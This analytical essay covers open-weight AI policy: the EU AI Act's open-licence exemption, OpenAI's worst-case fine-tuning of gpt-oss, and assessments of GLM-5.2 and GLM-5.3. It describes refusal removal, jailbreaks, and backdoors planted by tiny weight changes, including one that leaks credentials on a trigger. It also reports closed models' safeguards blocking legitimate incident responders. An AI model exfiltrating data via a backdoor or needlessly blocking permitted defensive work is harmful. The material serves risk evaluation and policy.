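Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a qualifying licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires users to get a further licence once they pass a certain size. Llama would fail because of a commercial clause that requires a further licence for services with more than 700 million users. Muse Spark Open also looks likely to fail, because of its revenue threshold. Glimmer's Apache licence meets the conditions.

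The guidelines are unclear about whether a provider can restrict unsafe uses of its model and keep the exemption. One passage allows no restrictions on use beyond requirements to credit the author and share the model on similar terms. A later passage lets licensors prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The later passage seems to be a deliberate exception, so a provider that bans the use of its model to develop biological weapons should still qualify for the exemption.

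Broader use restrictions put the provider's exemption at greater risk. The Gemma licence that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* examined also bans sexual chatbots, and that ban would be harder to defend on public safety grounds. A ban on military use might be proportionate, but it looks discriminatory if the licensor then lifts it for one country's agencies, as Meta did. The Open Source Initiative is stricter than the Commission because its definition of open source forbids discrimination between fields of use. A licence with a safety restriction could therefore qualify for the EU exemption without meeting that definition.

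According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The systemic-risk exception

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk. In either case, the provider loses all the exemptions that come with an open licence.

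A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using evidence such as benchmark scores, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model safe enough to escape the classification. The provider can therefore argue that its model is unable to cause the harm, but not that the model would refrain from causing it or be stopped. This rule makes sense for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

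The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, not the model's ability. When developers distil a model, they train it to imitate a larger one, and it can acquire much of the larger model's skill with a fraction of the computing. The guidelines don't require them to count the computing used to train the larger model, so a capable distilled model could fall below the threshold. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, though that doesn't show that Glimmer is dangerous or that it falls below the threshold. The Commission could designate a capable model below the threshold if it knew what the model could do, but the documents the exemption waives include the provider's test results, which might show this.

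The comparison with "the most advanced models" creates another gap, because that standard rises every year. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice make a weapon. An open model with the same skill today would be well behind the frontier, and its provider could truthfully say so, even though the model would be no less useful to the novice.

Most people who modify an open model have no duties under these rules. The Commission treats them as providers only if they change the model significantly, which as a rule of thumb means using more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone could remove an exempt model's safeguards and publish the result without having to produce any documentation. Applying the full duties to every hobbyist would be absurd, but the most worrying modifications often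 need little computing, so the amount used is a poor guide to which modifications matter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The exemption did not change when enforcement began, and Cooley described it in the same terms ten days later. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

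The Commission can download an open model and test it without asking the developer for access, which it can't do with a model behind an API. But withdrawing an open model removes only the official copy. Developers can also hardly monitor an open model after release, so the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand, as Özcan and colleagues explain. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

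### Can published weights replace the documents?

The exemption rests on the idea that a published model is already transparent. This is largely true for the information owed to companies that build on the model. They can test it on their own tasks before they rely on it, and the provider must still publish the model's capabilities and limitations.

Open release is a much weaker substitute for the documentation owed to the authorities. Somebody with the weights can run new tests, but can't find out which tests the developer ran before release, how hard the testers tried, or whether they saw something alarming and released the model anyway. The Commission accepts this reasoning for training data, and keeps the copyright policy and training summary compulsory because, as its guidelines note, open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data. Open release doesn't reveal the developer's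 test results either, but the Act waives the duty to record those.

Some developers publish such records voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its tests of gpt-oss. But Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Documentation also becomes less detailed as others adapt a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that a fine-tuned model's description was on average about half as long as the original's, and that about 30% of derived models had descriptions marked as automatically generated.

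Supporters of the exemption have two good arguments. Published weights allow outside scrutiny, which may reveal problems that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. The exemption also spares small teams and volunteers from keeping legal records on models they give away. The Act's recitals cite the contribution of open models to research and economic growth. Özcan and colleagues think the benefits are probably real, but they found few studies of open-weight AI and had to infer the benefits from research on open science and open-source software.

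The exemption doesn't depend on a developer's size, which weakens the argument about small developers. Meta can claim it for Glimmer, provided the model poses no systemic risk. But a three-person company that bans commercial use of its model, to stop larger rivals from selling it, has to produce the full documentation. The argument about outside inspection depends on somebody inspecting the models. Hugging Face hosts about two million models, and volunteers tend to study the famous ones. Even for those, most of the results come too late to affect the release.

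A narrower exemption would keep most of the benefits. Providers could still be excused from appointing a representative and writing separate guides for other companies, but would have to keep any safety test results they already had and hand them over on request. This would add almost no work for a small developer that had run no tests, though it might discourage some developers from testing. Özcan and colleagues go further, proposing that developers show how safe a model is before deciding how openly to release it, with wider access for models whose risks they can show are manageable.

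## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model that anyone may alter

The EU's exemption excuses many developers of open models from documenting their tests, but OpenAI published a long record of its own when it released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two text-only models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone alter them and pass on the result. OpenAI also issued a usage policy, but it can't enforce that policy any better than Meta could enforce Llama's. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

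OpenAI could not recall copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded. In a paper published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that a developer who regrets a release could stop offering the download, which slows the model's spread, or publish a safer replacement so that people lose interest in the old version. Neither step affects someone who has a copy and wants to keep it.

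Because anyone may alter gpt-oss, OpenAI had to find out before releasing it what other people could turn it into. Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Those figures apply to the models as released, but a determined attacker would alter a model before using it.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

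Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a different kind of test, in which OpenAI's researchers played an attacker. This attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a model of this quality from scratch. The researchers made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused requests. They also trained the model further in two dangerous fields, with one version for biology that used a web browser and one for hacking that trained on 264 practice challenges from security competitions. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because they thought gpt-oss was far below the danger level and further training was unlikely to close the gap.

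The researchers compared the altered models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" danger level. The biology comparison also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI used the results to answer whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach High in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group answered no to the first question, and OpenAI answered no to the second before it published the weights. No single score decided the final judgement, which Wallace and colleagues call a "holistic process" that also includes threat models and available safeguards.

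The table shows how the altered versions did.

| Test | Against o3 | Against the open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | About level with all three | Above the baseline of 20% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
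| Mistakes in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the median (42%) |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) |
| Professional hacking challenges | Three points worse | Not compared | No baseline |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared | No baseline |

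Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model. In the model card, which covers the final version, o3 also leads on laboratory knowledge.

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Much of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from using the browser. The original model had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there were none to end, and the hacking version did not try to use its browser in 74% of attempts. The researchers tried several other ways to raise the hacking score, and none added more than four percentage points.

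### How far below the line

The altered model beat a demanding human baseline on two of the four biology tests. OpenAI's claim that the model stayed below High therefore depended heavily on the other two, which tested finding mistakes in protocols. The outside reviewers suggested dropping the test on published protocols from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a signal the other tests did not.

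The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below its High threshold, and Stein-Perlman complained that the company never explained that decision. On July 17, 19 days before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although SecureBio's small test had found the agent no better than o3 at virology questions.

The altered gpt-oss was thus slightly weaker than a model that was close to the threshold, so OpenAI's inability argument did not have a wide margin in biology. A mistake would also have been more serious than with ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI could tighten or loosen that product's safeguards later. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence before publishing weights than before launching a product.

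### Whether an attacker could do better

OpenAI's first answer holds only if no later attacker gets much more out of the model than its own researchers did. The researchers were a strong stand-in for such an attacker, because few attackers have training software as good as OpenAI's, and Wallace and colleagues think assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. The model had also been trained extensively before release, which left less for anyone else to add.

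But they also list ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was simple, and other researchers have had better results when a model can hand parts of a task to helper agents. They also did not restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

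The biology material filtered out of gpt-oss's training data may not matter much. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on about twice as much biology, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests once both had stopped refusing. The filtering seems to have achieved little as a safeguard, but the similar scores also suggest that an attacker wouldn't gain much quickly by putting the material back. Filtering can work better, though. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found it more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues suspect that the results depend on how developers filter the data.

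An attacker can also just keep trying. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their hacking results in which the share of challenges solved at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single try, and α adjusts for the similarity between repeated tries. If α is 1, the tries are independent, and the formula is one minus the chance that every try fails. On this estimate, solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 tries per challenge. That would probably deter someone attacking a live system, where every failure risks discovery, but it might not deter a well-funded group that searches open-source code for flaws on its own machines.

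The tests must also track real danger, and a biology score is several steps removed from an attack. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues claim only that a poor score strongly suggests a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself. But many of the failures they saw had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time and tools badly and abandoned promising approaches. Someone who fixed these problems could raise the score without teaching the model anything new about security.

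### Little worse than what is already available

OpenAI's second question concerns "marginal" risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with the alternatives that already exist. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records a broad consensus that people should judge openness by this standard. If an attacker can download an equally dangerous model today, withholding another one protects hardly anybody and deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. Wallace and colleagues say they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publication. But being able to do so little seems a better argument for a strict absolute limit on risk than for a comparison with existing models.

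OpenAI's comparison was cautious in that it probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added beyond that of other open models. The company trained gpt-oss to be dangerous but tested the others largely unmodified, because it lacked the capacity to retrain them all. An attacker could have made those models more dangerous too.

The comparison was lenient in other respects. For each test, OpenAI asked whether any existing open model came close, and no single open model led on every test. A new model could therefore pass by coming a close second on each test, behind a different rival each time, even if it was the most useful overall. This matters less because attackers can switch between models, but switching takes effort. The scores also don't reflect how easy a model is to run, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. A model that fits on one processor could give an ability to people who couldn't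 run a bigger one.

The test on mistakes in unpublished protocols was an exception to "little worse", because even the unaltered gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open models. Experts wrote that test from procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so it may measure practical knowledge better than the other three. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

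OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. While OpenAI was still testing, other developers released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The new models made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss was no less dangerous than before.

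This effect can add up over many releases. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores up to four points higher than the best open model so far. SecureBio's tests put the altered gpt-oss about three to five points above DeepSeek R1, so four points is a realistic step. After ten such releases, the best open model could be 40 points better, even though every developer had followed the rule. The level can't come down again, because nobody can withdraw a published model. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

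A fixed ceiling would stop the climb, and OpenAI set one with its first question, but it binds only the developers who adopt it. If a competitor publishes a model above the ceiling, the marginal comparison supports publishing another, and a company under commercial pressure has an argument for raising its own limit.

The estimated risk of releasing an open model also depends on which existing models it is compared with. Özcan and colleagues describe open models as catching up with closed ones in only a few months, so a developer can set a higher baseline by including closed models. But attackers cannot use a closed model as freely if its safeguards work. OpenAI's biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by evading them. If real attackers get less than that from o3, releasing an open model of similar ability adds more to what they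 can do than the comparison suggests.

### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. In October, METR (2025) published an account of its part, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text.

METR first saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft results and transcripts came from a version of o4-mini that OpenAI had altered to try out the method, not from gpt-oss. The reviewers also had a one-hour session with the researchers. OpenAI would consider suggestions for better elicitation or more tests only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and it could carry them out within 14 business days. The deadline excluded slow work such as building a large new data set, which a real attacker could spend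 months on.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In response to the reviewers, OpenAI corrected a version of the published-protocols test that had overstated scores. It also added training data on finding mistakes in protocols, specified the imagined attacker's resources, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI did not adopt a proposal to use stronger scaffolding in all the tests, because it expected little further gain.

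METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the other. METR's table lists eight of the full 17 recommendations as carried out, whereas METR says OpenAI counted nine.

The unfinished recommendation mattered most for the release decision. METR had asked for clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not whether the result fell below those thresholds. OpenAI also asked METR to remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper on this point, because it considers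 drafts confidential. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

METR did not evaluate the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing it. OpenAI's threat model also left out people with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The Apache licence allows this, and such a release may be more likely than a criminal group spending a million dollars on training. METR did not approve gpt-oss, but its review gives outsiders good reason to trust the method more than they would have trusted the first draft.

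### A claim with no end date

OpenAI's claim that nobody could train gpt-oss to High capability has to remain true for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model. Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, by contrast, stopped applying within months.

The comparison with other open models has become less important. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that is right, open models should have caught up with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, by April 2026 at the latest. An attacker choosing a model today would then probably not start with gpt-oss. So gpt-oss adds less danger now than it did at release, but only because more capable models are freely available.

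The absolute claim, that gpt-oss falls short of High, is weaker than it was in 2025. Better scaffolding greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score, and it might fix many of gpt-oss's hacking failures. This does not show that the model can now reach High. In biology, Hong and colleagues' trial with novices offers some reassurance, though it was too small to rule out a large benefit.

A team led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI has since got past the protections of all 21 leading open-weight models it tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. This confirms that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. It doesn't show how capable the altered models are, which is what OpenAI wanted to find out.

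Updating OpenAI's answer would require repeating the worst-case test on gpt-oss with current tools. OpenAI couldn't recall the model after a bad result, but the result could serve as a warning to people who defend laboratories and software, and later developers would have a more accurate baseline. Casper and colleagues point out that the computing power needed to alter models makes such tests hard to run across thousands of them. Testers would have to concentrate on the most capable and most widely used models.

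### What other developers do

Thorough testing of open-weight models is rare. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models and use them to review 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

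These figures describe how developers evaluated their models. A model family that fulfilled none of the four may still be harmless, but anyone who claims so will need other evidence. The UK AI Security Institute regards worst-case tests of maliciously retrained versions as "a crucial step" for an open release. It also considers audits with full access to the model one of the two most important techniques for managing the risk, because testers who can only send prompts can't see what retraining would do.

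Built-in protections don't make up for missing tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 1 and Google's Gemma family among the open-weight models with no safeguards designed to survive alteration. Such safeguards might not have helped much, since the UK institute says people can easily undo the current ones.

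Cost is probably one reason so few developers do more. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and even OpenAI couldn't afford to retrain every model it used for comparison. A small developer could still remove the refusals from its own model and repeat the capability tests, which would cost less. Those tests would miss what further training in biology or hacking might add, but they would come closer than a refusal rate to measuring what an attacker would use.

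Governments have put little pressure on developers to run these tests. The EU has its exemption, and the voluntary American programme for reviewing models before release apparently excludes all open-weight models. Tech Policy Press attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. A developer that skips the tests can publish sooner, and more careful developers then compare their own models against a baseline that includes the untested one.

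## GLM-5.2: what an open licence tells a user or a government

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It offered nothing comparable to OpenAI's long account of its attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai had no published safety framework for the model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, notes that Z.ai also reported no results of its own on hacking skill or safeguards.

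Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, confirms that Z.ai released the model under the MIT License. It has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes. People who use it through another company may also have to accept that company's terms. NVIDIA, for example, offers a hosted copy under its own trial terms and model agreement, and lists the MIT License under "additional information".

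Z.ai could have attached the same licence to a harmless model or a sabotaged one, so the licence is not evidence that GLM-5.2 is either safe or dangerous. Some people think users can trust an open model because anyone can inspect it, and others think it must be dangerous because anyone can remove its safeguards, but both conclusions need evidence beyond the licence.

### How far behind the closed models

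UK AISI measured the gap in hacking skill between open and closed models by finding a closed model that performed about as well as GLM-5.2 and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, and where GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

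AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill, or may be bad at keeping a long plan going. The networks also had no defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

It also warns against using these results to judge other abilities. CAISI's scores show how much the gap can vary. For this comparison, CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off.

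| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hard security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

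GLM-5.2 is well behind on the first three tests and level on the fourth, where every model scores so close to full marks that the test could hardly reveal a gap. The ExploitBench scores are also evidence against a claim that GLM-5.2 equals Mythos Preview at hacking. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* had already judged that claim unproven.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology as well as cyber tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both, according to The Next Web. The cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 is incomplete because that model refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

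### What the model refuses

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in areas of biology that people could use for good or harm. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without an openly malicious purpose.

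The refusals may depend mainly on how somebody words a request, which would reconcile these results. That would be weak protection, because an attacker can leave out the purpose. Ten tasks without a refusal are still consistent with a true refusal rate as high as 26% on such work, at 95% confidence. But an attacker who meets a refusal can try again, which is how AISI got past the occasional refusals of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

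GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the results don't show that the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

Refusal results also depend on where the model runs. Z.ai can add filters to its hosted service and change them at any time. If SaferAI tested that service, its result describes the service as it was then. CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own servers, and it warns that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away or add their own filters, so a single refusal rate can't describe every copy. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and didn't test a version with the refusals removed.

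### What published weights leave unknown

The best reason to trust an open model is that outsiders can test it without the developer's permission. CAISI completed its assessment 22 days after the release. Irregular, the firm behind the misconfigured hacking tests, also ran its own copy, and its paper *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on short, bounded tasks. These tests are much more informative than Z.ai's silence. But because 753 billion parameters mean little to a reader, people learn about the model mostly by running it, and that doesn't reveal some important facts.

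GLM-5.2's open licence doesn't tell a user or a government what Z.ai trained the model on. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that F5 Labs, in research on Chinese open-weight models, found that developers mostly don't disclose their training data. Researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2, suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it to imitate those models without permission. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presents this as unproven and says that Z.ai did not respond. Z.ai's training records could settle the question far more easily than the weights can.

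The training data also affects how much a good score means. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test whose questions were not public. The tests may measure different skills, or some of the public questions may have been in GLM-5.2's training data. Outsiders can't tell which from the weights alone.

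Developers and tamperers can also hide behaviour in a model. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger, in one of Alibaba's open-weight models. When the model encountered the trigger while running in OpenAI's coding tool, it handed over the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. These experiments show that planting a backdoor is feasible, but they are not evidence that GLM-5.2 contains one.

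Running more tests does little to rule out a backdoor, because tests that never include the trigger can't show what the model does when the trigger appears, however many are run. CAISI also tried 31 public attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none took control of GLM-5.2. This was CAISI's most reassuring security result, but it doesn't help rule out a backdoor, because those attacks come from outside the model and a backdoor is already in the weights.

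Users also need to know whether they have the file that the developer released. In a joint paper that Help Net Security describes, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a cryptographic signature. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a secret key. Users compute the fingerprint of their own copy and check it against the signature. Microsoft and NVIDIA write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model is unsigned, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

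A valid signature shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since. A backdoor introduced during Z.ai's own training, whether deliberately or through carelessness, would still pass the check.

CAISI downloaded its copy from Hugging Face and ran a compressed version, which seemed to be the one Z.ai serves. To rule out errors in its set-up, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. That is a sensible check of performance, but a tampered copy could also pass it. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression can weaken a model's protections without hurting its performance, so CAISI's findings about refusals may not apply to a copy compressed differently.

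### How Hugging Face used the model

In the July breach, OpenAI's closed models carried out the attack, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate it. This is the strongest evidence against treating every capable open model as only a danger.

The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff needed a model to read large amounts of real attack code. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the safeguards blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that hindered the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company says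 the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems.

The defenders needed the same readiness to handle attack code that SaferAI counted against GLM-5.2. The licence allowed them to use the model commercially, but the model was useful because of its skill, and the data was protected because they ran the model in-house.

This is one case, reported by Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. It also doesn't prove that the weights had to be available to everyone. A closed developer could give vetted defenders a version that refuses less, though the defenders' data would then normally go to that developer. Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it, before they need it.

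### A stronger model from the same company

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the MIT License again.

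GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 differ much more in their ability to exploit software than in their licences, so comparing the licences would not reveal the change. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports results from Anthropic's tests. On one set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four, and GLM-5.2 in none. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

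Mythos Preview came out in April, so on this test an open model had nearly caught up in about four months. That matches the lower end of AISI's range, although AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who carried out Anthropic's tests, also report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ran the comparison itself, so other testers should repeat it. The claim about GLM-5.3's cyber skills has better support, because CAISI separately found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model too.

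Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Z.ai's delay gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3, which is a short time to find flaws, and organisations then have to install the fixes.

### The dispute over open weights

In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models increase transparency, help people find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools to match attackers' tools. Days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and said the opposite was at least as likely.

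Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, goes further than the letter and claims that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case doesn't resolve his objection about speed, because Hugging Face has AI engineers and the hardware to run a 1.51-terabyte model, and few hospitals have either.

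Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Closed models have weak safeguards too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. xAI and Google can repair their models, but nobody can repair every copy of GLM-5.2.

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government should review open models before release, as it does some closed ones, and outlaw those that fail. He opposes a general ban on open models. The usual objection to a review is that it would be pointless, because criminals will strip out whatever safeguards the government approved. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them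 or by training another model to imitate them.

A closed developer can refuse to fine-tune a model for a suspicious customer and can try to detect large-scale copying, which weakens that reply. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the refusals, train the model for attacks and measure what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The objection therefore only undermines reviews of refusal rates. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the related point that tests of misuse matter especially for open models because so few safeguards remain after release.

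A ban is harder to enforce. MacCarthy wants it to cover the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. GLM-5.2 is so large that most people would have to rent machines to use it, which supports his case. But nine providers were selling access to it on the marketplace OpenRouter a day after the release, as Willison noted. CAISI took another three weeks to finish its tests. A ban after those tests would have made the model harder to find without removing existing copies. It could also have taken a useful tool from law-abiding defenders a week before Hugging Face needed it. MacCarthy accepts that companies outside US jurisdiction are the main gap, and wants the United States and China to cooperate on dangerous models.

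Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the decision to publish weights currently rests on each developer's judgement. They propose standards that become stricter as models become more capable. Without such standards, developers can judge their models against one another's releases. In November, the developer of the open-weight model Beam rated the model's cyber risk "Limited", partly because its abilities were consistent with those of comparable open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* adds that Beam was still behind the leading models.

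The table sorts the main claims in the dispute by the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Used to argue for | What it rests on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading open models are only months behind at hacking | Limits | Evaluation | Other abilities, and how long the gap will last |
| GLM-5.2 will help build exploits | Limits | Evaluation | How much this adds to what attackers already have |
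| Nobody can monitor or recall every copy | Limits | Containment: the developer no longer controls access | Whether the model can do serious harm |
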